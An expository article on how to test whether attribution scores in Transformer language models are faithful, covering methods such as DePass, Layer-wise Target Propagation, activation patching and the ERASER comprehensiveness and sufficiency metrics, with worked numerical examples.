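# Testing the faithfulness of attribution scores in Transformers: tokens, components and subspaces

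## What attribution scores claim and how a claim can be tested

Attribution methods assign each part of a neural network's input or interior an attribution score, which is meant to measure how much that part contributed to a chosen output. In a language model, the parts can be words in the prompt, units inside the network, or directions in the vectors that the network computes. Researchers use the scores to find out why a model gave a wrong answer, look for bias, and choose where to edit it. These uses assume that the scores match what the model relied on. That assumption needs testing because different methods often give conflicting scores for the same model and prompt.

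### Inside a decoder Transformer

The Transformer is the dominant design for language models, and the decoder-only kind generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still popular in this research because of its size, has 12 layers. Google's Gemma-3-4B-it has 34 layers and uses vectors of 2,560 numbers.

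Each token position in a Transformer has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it rather than overwriting it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole description on this fact. Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads assign a weight to each earlier position and bring information from those positions to the current one. MLP blocks (also called feedforward blocks) work on one position at a time. They consist of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

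After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final position's vector into one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since every step before that was an addition, the logits split into a sum (leaving aside a normalisation step):

$$f(x) = \Big(x_n + \sum_{l,h}\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} + \sum_{l}\mathrm{MLP}^{l}\Big)W_U$$

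Here $x_n$ is the last token's starting vector, $l$ indexes layers and $h$ indexes heads. Each term in the sum is a component's direct contribution to the output. A head also changes what later layers compute, but its term does not include this indirect effect.

### One prompt, three kinds of score

A competent model completes the prompt "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A token score for "France" could be the probability of "Paris" on the full prompt minus its probability when "France" is removed. A large score amounts to the claim that the model relied on that word.

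Token scores don't always match what a reader would expect. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores for a prompt about an artist who lives in "Berlin, the capital of", which the model completed with "Germany". The word "capital" received 5.27 and "Berlin" only 3.48. The model may have relied more on "capital", or the method may have misallocated the credit, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

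Component scores measure how much parts inside the model, such as attention heads, contribute to its output. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on capital-city prompts. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average over prompts about many countries, and measured the fall in the right capital's logit. Head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 stood out. Both attend mainly to the country and carry its name to the final position, where a later MLP block shifts the representation from "France" towards "Paris". *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a slightly different account of the larger GPT-2 Medium, reporting seven heads in layers 14 to 21 that attend to the country and promote the capital itself. A high component score is compatible with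 either account, because it measures the size of a component's contribution and not what the component does.

A subspace is a direction, or a set of directions, in the activation vectors. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, assign each word a direction $\hat d$ at each layer: roughly, the change at that layer which would most raise the word's logit at the output. The dot product $h\cdot\hat d_{\text{France}}$ then scores how much "France" the vector $h$ holds. To test such a score, they remove that amount and add a multiple of it along another country's direction:

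$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d_{\text{France}})\,\hat d_{\text{France}} + s\,|h\cdot\hat d_{\text{France}}|\,\hat d_{\text{Japan}}$$

With $s=2$, at layer 20 of Gemma-3-4B-it, the edit made the model give the new country's capital for 73% of country pairs. An edit of the same size along a random direction never did. Pasting in the whole vector from a prompt about the other country worked 99% of the time, so the single direction captures much of what the model uses at that position, though not everything. (The swap is also a small edit, moving the vector by only 1–5% of its length, which explains part of the shortfall.)

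The same study gives a reason to distrust scores based on what a vector appears to contain. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers could read the state's name at both the city token and the final position. Swapping the state at the city token could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the state information at the final position. A method that scored positions by whether the state could be read there would have marked both.

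### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they match what the model uses to produce its output, and plausible to the degree that they look right to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers repeatedly conflate the two and that this is dangerous. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

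Explanations can help people without being faithful, so their helpfulness doesn't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would distrust answers with silly-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

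The running example has the same problem. Suppose a poorly trained model outputs "Paris" after any sentence that begins "The capital of". Highlighting "France" would still look right to anyone who knows some geography, but it would be false because the model's output doesn't depend on that word.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. In much of the work they surveyed, researchers declared a method unfaithful after finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg think a counterexample can always be found, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must be wrong on some inputs. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

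A definition that makes room for degrees comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs. They define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and they set two conditions. The first is agreement. If $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the logit when someone carries out the intervention, and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the scores alone predict, then

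$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi.$$

Suppose the scores imply that removing "France" will lower the logit for "Paris" by 6, but the logit falls by 5.5. The error is 0.5, so the scores pass at a tolerance of 1 but fail at 0.1. The second condition, validity, requires that such altered states occurred in training. Otherwise the input is off-distribution, and the model's response may reveal little about how it normally operates.

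Validity is a strict requirement, because a standard model that never saw inputs with missing tokens fails it under deletion, however good the scores are. Guide Labs builds models that meet the condition by training on masked text, so the company has a stake in the definition, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. It is still useful to define faithfulness relative to a type of perturbation, because scores can correctly predict the effect of deleting a word but not the effect of swapping it, and simply calling them "faithful" would hide this difference.

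### Where the scores come from

Most methods belong to one of four families.

- Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as a part changes very slightly. Some multiply that rate by the part's value, and others average it along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- Attention methods read the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens, sometimes combining them across layers. Raw attention weights have a poor record as explanations.
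- Decomposition methods split the model's vectors into additive pieces and trace each piece through the layers, usually with attention weights and neuron activations frozen. Several offer additive completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the output.
- Perturbation and patching methods change a part and record what happens.

The last family needs three more terms. Ablation replaces a part's value with zero, an average or another uninformative value, to see what depends on it. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. That input is often a counterfactual input, which differs from the original in a controlled way, usually so that the right answer changes. "The capital of Italy is" would be a counterfactual input for the running example.

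Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that work on tokens and work on components developed separately but use much the same techniques. Blanking out a token and patching a head are both perturbations, and gradients can approximate both with less compute. Tests designed for tokens, along with their flaws, therefore transfer to components fairly easily.

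### The general shape of a test

A set of scores is a claim about which parts matter more than others. If "France" outranks "The", then deleting "France" should weaken the prediction of "Paris" more than deleting "The" does. To test such a claim, researchers usually score every part, intervene on those ranked highest or lowest, and measure the output. Removing the top-ranked parts tests comprehensiveness, and keeping only those parts tests sufficiency. They then repeat the procedure with rival methods and with random scores.

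The random scores are needed to interpret the others. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attribution methods on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including the paper's own decomposition method, LTP. One task was judging the sentiment of film reviews. Keeping only the tokens that a plain gradient ranked highest gave a summary score of 84.58 for preserving the model's answer, while keeping random tokens gave 85.93 and LTP reached 99.51. Random tokens scored so high because sentiment is spread across a review, so almost any selection of words retains some of it.

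A swap can be a more specific test than a deletion. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from a university interpretability group, suggests changing "France" to "Italy" and checking that the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". This is more specific because many kinds of damage could make "Paris" less likely, but few would produce "Rome".

All these tests check the consequences of the scores because the correct scores are usually unknown. Nobody has them for a large model, and as Jacovi and Goldberg note, people who already understood the model well enough to write them down would not need the explanation. Human annotators can mark the words that ought to matter, but agreement with them measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. It misleads most when the model is wrong, since the model may have relied on words other than those that should have driven its answer.

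Bau Lab's page calls ablation "ground truth", which is too strong. The same page lists unnatural inputs among ablation's drawbacks. Ablation is also an attribution method, so it has an advantage in any comparison that uses ablation as the test.

### Four choices behind every result

The tester must first choose which output to measure. One option is the probability of "Paris". Another is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", which cancels effects that only make the model more likely to name a city. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies failures using the logit of the wrong token the model preferred minus that of a plausible alternative. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, because they found that using probability can miss components that work against the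 right answer. After a corrupted prompt, the right answer's probability is often already close to zero, so a harmful component has little room to lower it.

The choice of intervention can change the finding itself. Zhang and Nanda describe patching as three runs: a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), a corrupted prompt, and the corrupted prompt again with one internal value restored from the clean run. They normalise the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

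$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. They then corrupted the prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to the subject's vectors and by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, which had earlier led researchers to locate factual recall in the middle layers. With replaced subjects the peak was no longer salient. However many neighbouring layers they restored at once, the noise peak in this model was two to five times as high. The gap can also run the other way: on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the more concentrated effect. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution, though they call their evidence tentative and stop short of dismissing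 the noise results as illusory.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also prefers counterfactual prompts to zeros, averages and noise, on the grounds that they trace the difference between two prompts. Patching between the France and Italy prompts can reveal what carries the country, but it will tend to miss what encodes that the question is about a capital, because that is the same in both prompts. Finding that would require another pair, such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is".

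The result of a deletion test also depends on how much it removes. Deleting one token from a five-word prompt removes a fifth of the text, while gradients describe the effects of tiny changes. As Madsen and colleagues observe, a gradient score can be right about tiny changes and still fail a deletion test, unless the model behaves almost linearly over the larger change. Some methods also credit only a handful of tokens, while others credit nearly all of them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this difference in density can affect the evaluation. For instance, if a test masks tokens in proportion to their scores, two methods may leave the model with very different amounts of text.

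Finally, the measurements have to be summarized in a number. Jantsch and colleagues compared LTP with exact activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists overlapped by 70%. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads but 0.905 among the heads with a real causal effect. Jantsch and colleagues explain the low figure by some 900 heads that do almost nothing, whose order is mostly noise. That explanation is reasonable, but readers who saw only the 0.39 would judge the method very differently from readers who saw only the 0.905.

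## Why scores that add up to the output can still be wrong

Attribution scores can sum to the output, a property called additive completeness, without being faithful. If the logit for "Paris" is 17 and the scores of the words in the prompt also total 17, the scores account for the whole logit, but the split among the words can still be wrong. Hong and colleagues list completeness next to faithfulness among the advantages of DePass, their decomposition method, and warn that methods without completeness may compromise faithfulness.

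Completeness requires only that the scores add up to the output, so many different sets of scores can satisfy it. On the prompt "The capital of France is", DePass assigns −0.30 to the start-of-text marker, 1.20 to "The", 8.94 to "capital", 1.02 to "of", 5.06 to "France" and 1.20 to "is". These add up to 17.12, the logit of "Paris". Giving each of the six tokens about 2.85 would produce the same total, and so would swapping the scores of "France" and "is".

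Real methods differ in this way too. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, is also complete in theory, meaning its scores sum to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path. Hong and colleagues ran it on the same prompt as DePass and scaled both sets of scores to sum to 1. DePass gave "France" 0.30 and "capital" 0.52, while Integrated Gradients gave them 0.00 and 0.84. At least one of the two methods is wrong about how much the model relied on "France", and we can't tell which from the totals.

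### How DePass divides a forward pass

DePass writes the residual stream at each position $i$ as a sum of $M$ parts:

$$X_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M} X_{\text{dec}}[i,m]$$

To compute token scores, the method splits the vector at each position into one part per input token. At the start, the part for the position's own token equals the whole vector, and the other parts are zero. The method then runs the model again, carrying each part through the layers separately while keeping certain quantities fixed at their values from the original run.

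1. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size. DePass takes that size from the whole vector and divides every part by it.
2. In attention, DePass keeps the original weight $A_{ij}$ that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and moves each part with it. For one head, part $m$ at position $i$ gains $\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,\tilde X_{\text{dec}}[j,m]\,W_{VO}$, where $\tilde X$ is the normalised vector and $W_{VO}$ is the head's fixed matrix.
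3. In an MLP block, neuron $k$ adds its vector $v_k$, scaled by its activation $m_{i,k}$. DePass keeps the activation and shares the neuron's output among the parts.

The shares depend on how strongly each part points along the neuron's input vector $f_k$:

$$a_{i,m,k} = f_k\cdot X_{\text{dec}}[i,m], \qquad \alpha_{i,m,k} = \frac{e^{a_{i,m,k}}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{i,m',k}}}$$

Part $m$ then gains $\sum_k \alpha_{i,m,k}\,m_{i,k}\,v_k$. After the last layer, each part's score is its dot product with the unembedding vector of "Paris".

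The parts always sum to the original state. With the size and the attention weights fixed, the first two steps are linear, so processing the parts separately and adding the results is the same as processing the whole vector. In the third step, each neuron's shares sum to one, so the parts together gain exactly what the neuron added. The total is preserved for any shares that sum to one, even if a rule assigns every neuron's entire output to the first token in the prompt.

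Additivity is still useful because it lets users subtract one set of scores from another. Hong and colleagues also scored the same prompt for the continuation "known" (as in "France is known"). The difference between the two columns explains why the model preferred "Paris" to "known".

| Token | Score for "Paris" | Score for "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (opening marker) | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
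| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Total | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

"Capital" has the highest score when the scores explain "Paris" alone, but "France" has the highest score when they explain why the model predicted "Paris" rather than "known". Whether any of these scores is faithful still depends on the sharing rule.

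### Credit for a part that contributed nothing

Consider one neuron at the position of "France", and three of the parts there, those for "capital", "France" and "is". Because "is" comes later in the prompt and a decoder Transformer only passes information forward, "is" cannot have influenced this position, so its part should be zero. Suppose the dot products with the neuron's input vector are 2, 1 and 0, and the neuron passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its activation is 3. The table compares the softmax rule with a proportional rule, which divides each dot product by the sum of the three.

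| Part | Dot product | Softmax share | Softmax credit | Proportional share | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 2 | 66.5% | 2.00 | 66.7% | 2.00 |
| France | 1 | 24.5% | 0.73 | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| is | 0 | 9.0% | 0.27 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Total | 3 | 100% | 3.00 | 100% | 3.00 |

Both sets of scores add up exactly to the neuron's output. But the softmax rule assigns 9% of that output to a word that could not affect the neuron, because softmax turns a score of 0 into $e^0 = 1$ before normalizing.

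The example follows the equations in the paper, which make no exception for zero parts. In the released code, TsinghuaC3I's *DePass Attribution Toolkit*, the sharing rule is a setting, and the quick-start example sets it to softmax. An implementation could skip parts that are exactly zero before dividing the credit. That would fix this case but not the general problem, since a part with a dot product of 0.01 would still receive about 9%. The effect also grows with the number of such parts. If the example had a hundred parts at or near zero instead of one, they would together receive about 91% of the credit, and "capital" would receive 7%.

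DePass's published scores show a trace of this. For the prompt "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the model's tokenizer splits the first word in two, and DePass gave "Catal" 6.16 and "onia" 1.27, or 7.43 together. When Hong and colleagues treated the word as a single part from the start, it scored only 6.38. The next five words gained between 0.17 and 0.23 each, which accounts for nearly all of the missing 1.05. Grouping the pieces of "Catalonia" thus raised the score of "of" from 1.36 to 1.59. We would expect such similar gains if each part receives a roughly flat share just for being on the list. Under the proportional rule, the regrouping would have changed nothing, because a merged part's share is the sum of its pieces' shares.

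Proportional sharing is unstable when the parts nearly cancel. If two parts have dot products of 3 and −2.9, they sum to 0.1, and their shares are 30 and −29. The credits still add up, but a small change in either part would change them a lot. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), an older family of decomposition methods, has the same problem in linear layers, where it also shares credit proportionally. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a small constant to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming too large. Softmax shares avoid this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1. But they can't be negative, so a part that worked against the neuron's firing still gets some credit for it.

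### Three sharing rules compared

Hong and colleagues compared the softmax rule with two alternatives on Llama-2-7b-chat, using Known_1000, a set of factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". Their linear-weighted rule splits the activation linearly, as the proportional rule does. Their linear-norm rule subtracts the smallest value, so that no share is negative, then divides by the sum. For each rule, they ranked the tokens by score, removed or kept the top ones, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, as a percentage of its original value.

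| Sharing rule | Fall after removing top 10% | Removing top 20% | Removing top 50% | Keeping only top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 | 87.1 | 98.2 | 81.6 |
| Linear-norm | 64.8 | 73.6 | 96.6 | 87.7 |
| Linear-weighted | 59.4 | 66.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 |

A faithful ranking should produce large falls in the removal columns and a small fall in the last column. Softmax does best in every column. All three rules divide each neuron's output completely, so completeness cannot explain the 21-point gap at 10%.

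The rule that treats a zero part correctly comes last, which is awkward for the previous example. One likely reason is the cancellation problem, which could scatter large positive and negative credits over unimportant tokens. Another is that the softmax rule's exponential exaggerates the lead of the strongest part, and a rule does well on this test by finding that part. The prompts are short, so 10% of one is about one token. The 80.8 and the 59.4 therefore mostly reflect which token each rule ranks first, and whether "is" receives 0.27 or nothing hardly affects them. Hong and colleagues say that the softmax rule has a "heuristic origin" and justify it by these results. The results are a reasonable ground for using the rule to find the top token in a factual prompt, but a weaker one for trusting the size of the smaller scores.

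Completeness is more useful for checking code. Arras and colleagues note that LRP scores sum exactly to the logit only when all the model's biases (constants that layers add regardless of input) are zero, and that setting them to zero gives a sanity check on an implementation. The attribution library Captum has a function that compares the sum of the LRP scores with the model's output. A large gap points to a bug. If the gap is small, the program is applying its sharing rule correctly, but the rule itself may still be poor.

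### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. It then copies value vectors according to those weights. DePass traces what a head copies but treats the weights as given. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cover the flow through values and outputs and do not explain how queries and keys interact.

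The omission can matter a great deal. In an invented example, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and a head at the last position attends 90% to "Mary" and 10% to the first "John". Copying "Mary" at full weight would add 5 to the logit of "Mary", and copying "John" would add nothing, so the head contributes 4.5. But the head attends more to "Mary" only because the second "John" has altered the query. Without that word, the head would split its attention evenly and contribute 2.5.

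With the weights frozen, "Mary" receives all 4.5 and the second "John" receives 0, even though it helps determine where the head attends. The scores sum exactly to the head's contribution, but replacing the second "John" would reduce that contribution by 2. A user who trusted the scores would wrongly conclude that this head made no use of the word.

DePass can't easily extend its approach to cover this. An attention weight depends on the product of a query and a key. If both are sums of parts, the product expands into one term for every pair:

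$$\Big(\sum_m q_m\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_n k_n\Big) = \sum_{m,n} q_m\cdot k_n$$

A prompt of 100 tokens would need up to 10,000 terms for a single weight in a single head. Many of those terms would belong to two tokens, and the sum doesn't determine how to split them. Hong and colleagues regard this as an open problem, partly because the number of terms grows quadratically with prompt length and partly because the interactions are hard to put in a form that people can interpret.

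Other complete methods also hold the attention weights constant, and some simplify further. ALTI-Logit, as Arras and colleagues describe it, holds them constant and does not trace the output of MLP blocks back to the input. It reports what each MLP block added at the final position as a separate entry. The token scores and these entries sum to the logit, so the method is complete, but part of the logit is not attributed to any token. An earlier extension of LRP to Transformers froze attention as well. AttnLRP, a later variant, passes credit back to queries and keys, but to do so it gives up exact conservation at the softmax.

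### Sending the target backward

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), the method of Jantsch and colleagues, makes a similar trade. It also reverses the direction of DePass. Instead of carrying many parts forward to the output, LTP starts from the unembedding vector of the target, such as "Paris", and carries this one vector back to the input. At each position it arrives as an effective target $t^{(0)}$, and a token's score is the dot product of its starting vector with the effective target there:

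$$S = x^{(0)}\cdot t^{(0)}$$

Going back through a layer, the method adds to the target whatever the MLP block and then the attention block send back:

$$t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = t^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{MLP}}\big(t^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad t^{(l)} = t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + g_{\text{attn}}\big(t_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

The reversal saves time because a single backward pass can score every token, head and neuron. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring SQuAD v2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions with long passages, took 129 seconds with LTP and 5,452 seconds with DePass. The reversal works only if each layer's rule is linear in the vector it handles. DePass's softmax is not linear, because each part's share depends on all the other parts, so no single backward vector could reproduce its scores.

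Neurons in Llama and most other recent models multiply two numbers, a content value and a gate that determines how much of the content passes. LTP computes the credit along both paths. Holding either number fixed sends the neuron's whole contribution back through the other. For the gate path, LTP first replaces the gate's curved activation function with a straight line from zero to its current value. Counting both paths in full would double the total, so LTP halves each. If the gate is 2 and the content is 3, each path receives 3 of the contribution of 6, and the scores still add up to the output.

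Attention has three paths. The value path gets a weight of 0.5, and the query and key paths get 0.25 each. On the value path the attention weights are fixed and the credit is exact, as in DePass. For queries and keys, LTP measures how much a small rise in the pre-softmax score for position $j$ would change the head's contribution to the target:

$$\delta_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i)\cdot t'$$

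Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the value at position $j$, $\bar v_i$ is the weighted average of the values the head already copies, and $t'$ is the target after passing back through the head's output matrix. More attention to a position helps only if the value there is better for the target than that average. LTP multiplies each $\delta_{ij}$ by the pre-softmax score and assigns the result to the query and to the key.

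In the example with the two names, the scores now sum to about 2.74 instead of 4.5. A split of 90 to 10 corresponds to pre-softmax scores of about 2.2 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". The average value is worth 4.5, so $\delta$ for "Mary" is 0.9 × (5 − 4.5) = 0.45, and multiplying by 2.2 gives 0.99. After weighting, "Mary" receives 2.25 through the value path and 0.25 through the key path. The second "John" receives 0.25 through the query path, which is better than the zero it got with attention frozen but still far below the drop of 2 that replacing it would cause.

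Jantsch and colleagues trace the loss to softmax, which produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. A head that favors no position still copies an average of all positions, and this contribution behaves like a bias term that can't be attributed to any query or key. Arras and colleagues give the same explanation for AttnLRP, whose softmax rule LTP adopts. A rule that forced the scores to add up to the output would have to assign this contribution to some input anyway, and Jantsch and colleagues chose a stable approximation over an exact total.

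They measured the gap on 200 prompts from Known 1000, the collection of facts that Hong and colleagues also used. The normalised mean residual at the input was 0.73 for LTP, 1.01 for Input×Gradient, which multiplies each token's vector by its gradient, and 6.592 for the plain gradient. The natural reading is that the residual is the distance between the summed scores and the logit, as a fraction of the logit. If so, LTP comes closest of the three to completeness, but its scores still miss nearly three-quarters of the output. The reported loss per layer supports this reading, since it averages about 2.3%, which comes to 0.74 over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the same reading, giving every token a score of zero would produce a residual of exactly 1, so Input×Gradient does no better than that. The plain gradient's figure means little, because a gradient measures sensitivity and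 isn't in units of the logit.

Even so, LTP's scores tend to do better than DePass's when researchers remove or keep tokens. Jantsch and colleagues summarise such tests by taking the answer's average probability when only the top tokens are kept and subtracting its average probability when those tokens are removed. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LTP scored 28.09 and DePass 16.28 on Known 1000, and LTP scored 74.78 and DePass 59.16 on SQuAD v2.0. On film reviews, LTP scored 30.17, DePass −15.84 and random scores 1.49, so DePass did worse than chance there even though its scores sum exactly to the logit. The order was reversed for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Known 1000, where DePass scored 20.50 and LTP 15.83.

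DePass and LTP differ in many ways, so a comparison within LTP is more informative. Jantsch and colleagues varied the weight on the value path, again on film reviews, while keeping the two neuron paths at one half each. With the weight at 0.5, the summary score was 38.26. At 1, the query and key paths drop out, which restores exact additivity according to the method's equations, and the score fell to 28.37. At 0, with queries and keys only, it fell to 6.78. The complete version did worse than the incomplete one at 0.5 because it left out the query and key paths, which the model used. However, the test favours scores that include routing, since removing a token also changes where the heads attend. The result also doesn't show that incompleteness is itself an advantage. LTP drops second-order interactions, and Jantsch and colleagues expect the method to degrade where components depend heavily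 on one another.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The failures so far came from particular sharing rules, but a different complete method would not necessarily avoid them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a method is both complete and linear, its scores can be no better than random guessing as a guide to certain facts about the model. Complete means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the given input and its output on a baseline. Linear means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method from game theory, have both properties. Hong and colleagues cite the result as a problem for gradient methods.

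Suppose a model has a single input feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and its output is also 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1. But the output might rise steadily between the two points, or it might rise to 3 halfway along and still be falling when the feature reaches 1. Increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. The score is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which way the output will move. Linearity helps extend this to many features, because a model can be a sum of one-feature functions, each shaped like one of these.

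The conclusion depends on three assumptions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain pairs like the one above, a condition neural networks easily meet. The user must be relying on the scores without other knowledge that would rule out one of the pair. And the question must be about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether a small change to a feature would alter the output or whether the model relies on a spurious feature. The theorems are worst-case results. They show that completeness and linearity can't explain why Integrated Gradients succeeds when it does, but they don't show that it fails on any given language model or prompt.

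The theorems don't strictly apply to DePass. They treat an attribution method as something applied to a function, but DePass's scores depend on the network's internal vectors, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. The theorems don't apply to LTP either, because it isn't complete. These exceptions don't guarantee that either method's scores are faithful. For the questions the theorems cover, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly on altered inputs to find out.

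## Removing and keeping tokens

Comprehensiveness tests whether a prediction needs the top-scored tokens, and sufficiency tests whether it needs anything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined both as losses of probability:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here $x$ is the full text, $r$ is the set of top-scored tokens, and $m$ is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Both metrics measure a drop in this probability, so a faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. A negative value means the model became more confident in that prediction after the change.

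Results depend on how many tokens $r$ contains, so DeYoung and colleagues average over five levels: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. On film reviews, they compared attention weights with LIME, a method that perturbs the text many times and fits a simple model to the results. Attention agreed better with the words that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure where random scores got 0.259. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129. Attention was the more plausible of the two and the less faithful, at least by this test. (LIME has a head start, since it learns its scores from perturbed text and the test perturbs text too.)

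### A worked example

Suppose a method explains the prediction of "Paris" by ranking "France" first and "capital" second. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| The capital of France is | 0.80 |
| The capital of is | 0.10 |
| The of is | 0.02 |
| France | 0.04 |
| capital France | 0.60 |

Removing the top word lowers the model's output by 0.70 and removing the top two lowers it by 0.78, so comprehensiveness averages 0.74. Keeping only the top word lowers the output by 0.76 and keeping only the top two lowers it by 0.20, so sufficiency averages 0.48.

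Other papers report the same measurements differently. Hong and colleagues keep the names but express the change as a share of the original probability:

$$\Delta p = \left|\frac{p(\hat y\mid x) - p(\hat y\mid \tilde x)}{p(\hat y\mid x)}\right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the answer and $\tilde x$ is the altered prompt. Jantsch and colleagues report what remains instead of what is lost. They call the result "disruption" when they remove the top tokens and "recovery" when they keep them, and their total is recovery minus disruption. Some of their recovery scores for components exceed 100, so the unit is presumably a percentage of the original probability.

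| Measure | Top word | Top two | Average | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, % lost | 87.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | Higher |
| Disruption, % remaining | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Lower |
| Sufficiency, % lost | 95 | 25 | 60 | Lower |
| Recovery, % remaining | 5 | 75 | 40 | Higher |

The total here is 40 − 7.5 = 32.5. The names can mislead because a low disruption score means that removing the tokens disrupted the prediction a lot. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) keeps the ERASER names but reverses the direction of both scores, so low comprehensiveness and high sufficiency are good.

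The absolute value in Hong and colleagues' formula can also mislead. If keeping only the top tokens raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the formula gives a change of 80%, which looks like a large drop.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A test at one level checks which tokens are in the top group, but not their order. In the example, a method that ranked "capital" above "France" would get the same result at two words. A deletion curve also tests the order, by plotting the probability as the tester removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts from a blank prompt and restores the tokens in the same order.

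The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC). A faithful ranking makes the deletion curve fall early, so its area is small, and the insertion curve rise early, so its area is large. Disruption and recovery are areas of this kind.

Some papers report the area over the curve, which again reverses whether a higher or lower score is better. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which introduces a second-derivative method, describes its deletion score as an area under the probability curve and says that higher is better. These conflict because a good ranking makes that area small. The paper also deletes tokens from the bottom of the ranking upwards and measures the gap between the two curves. This gap is useful because it cancels some of the damage that any deletion causes.

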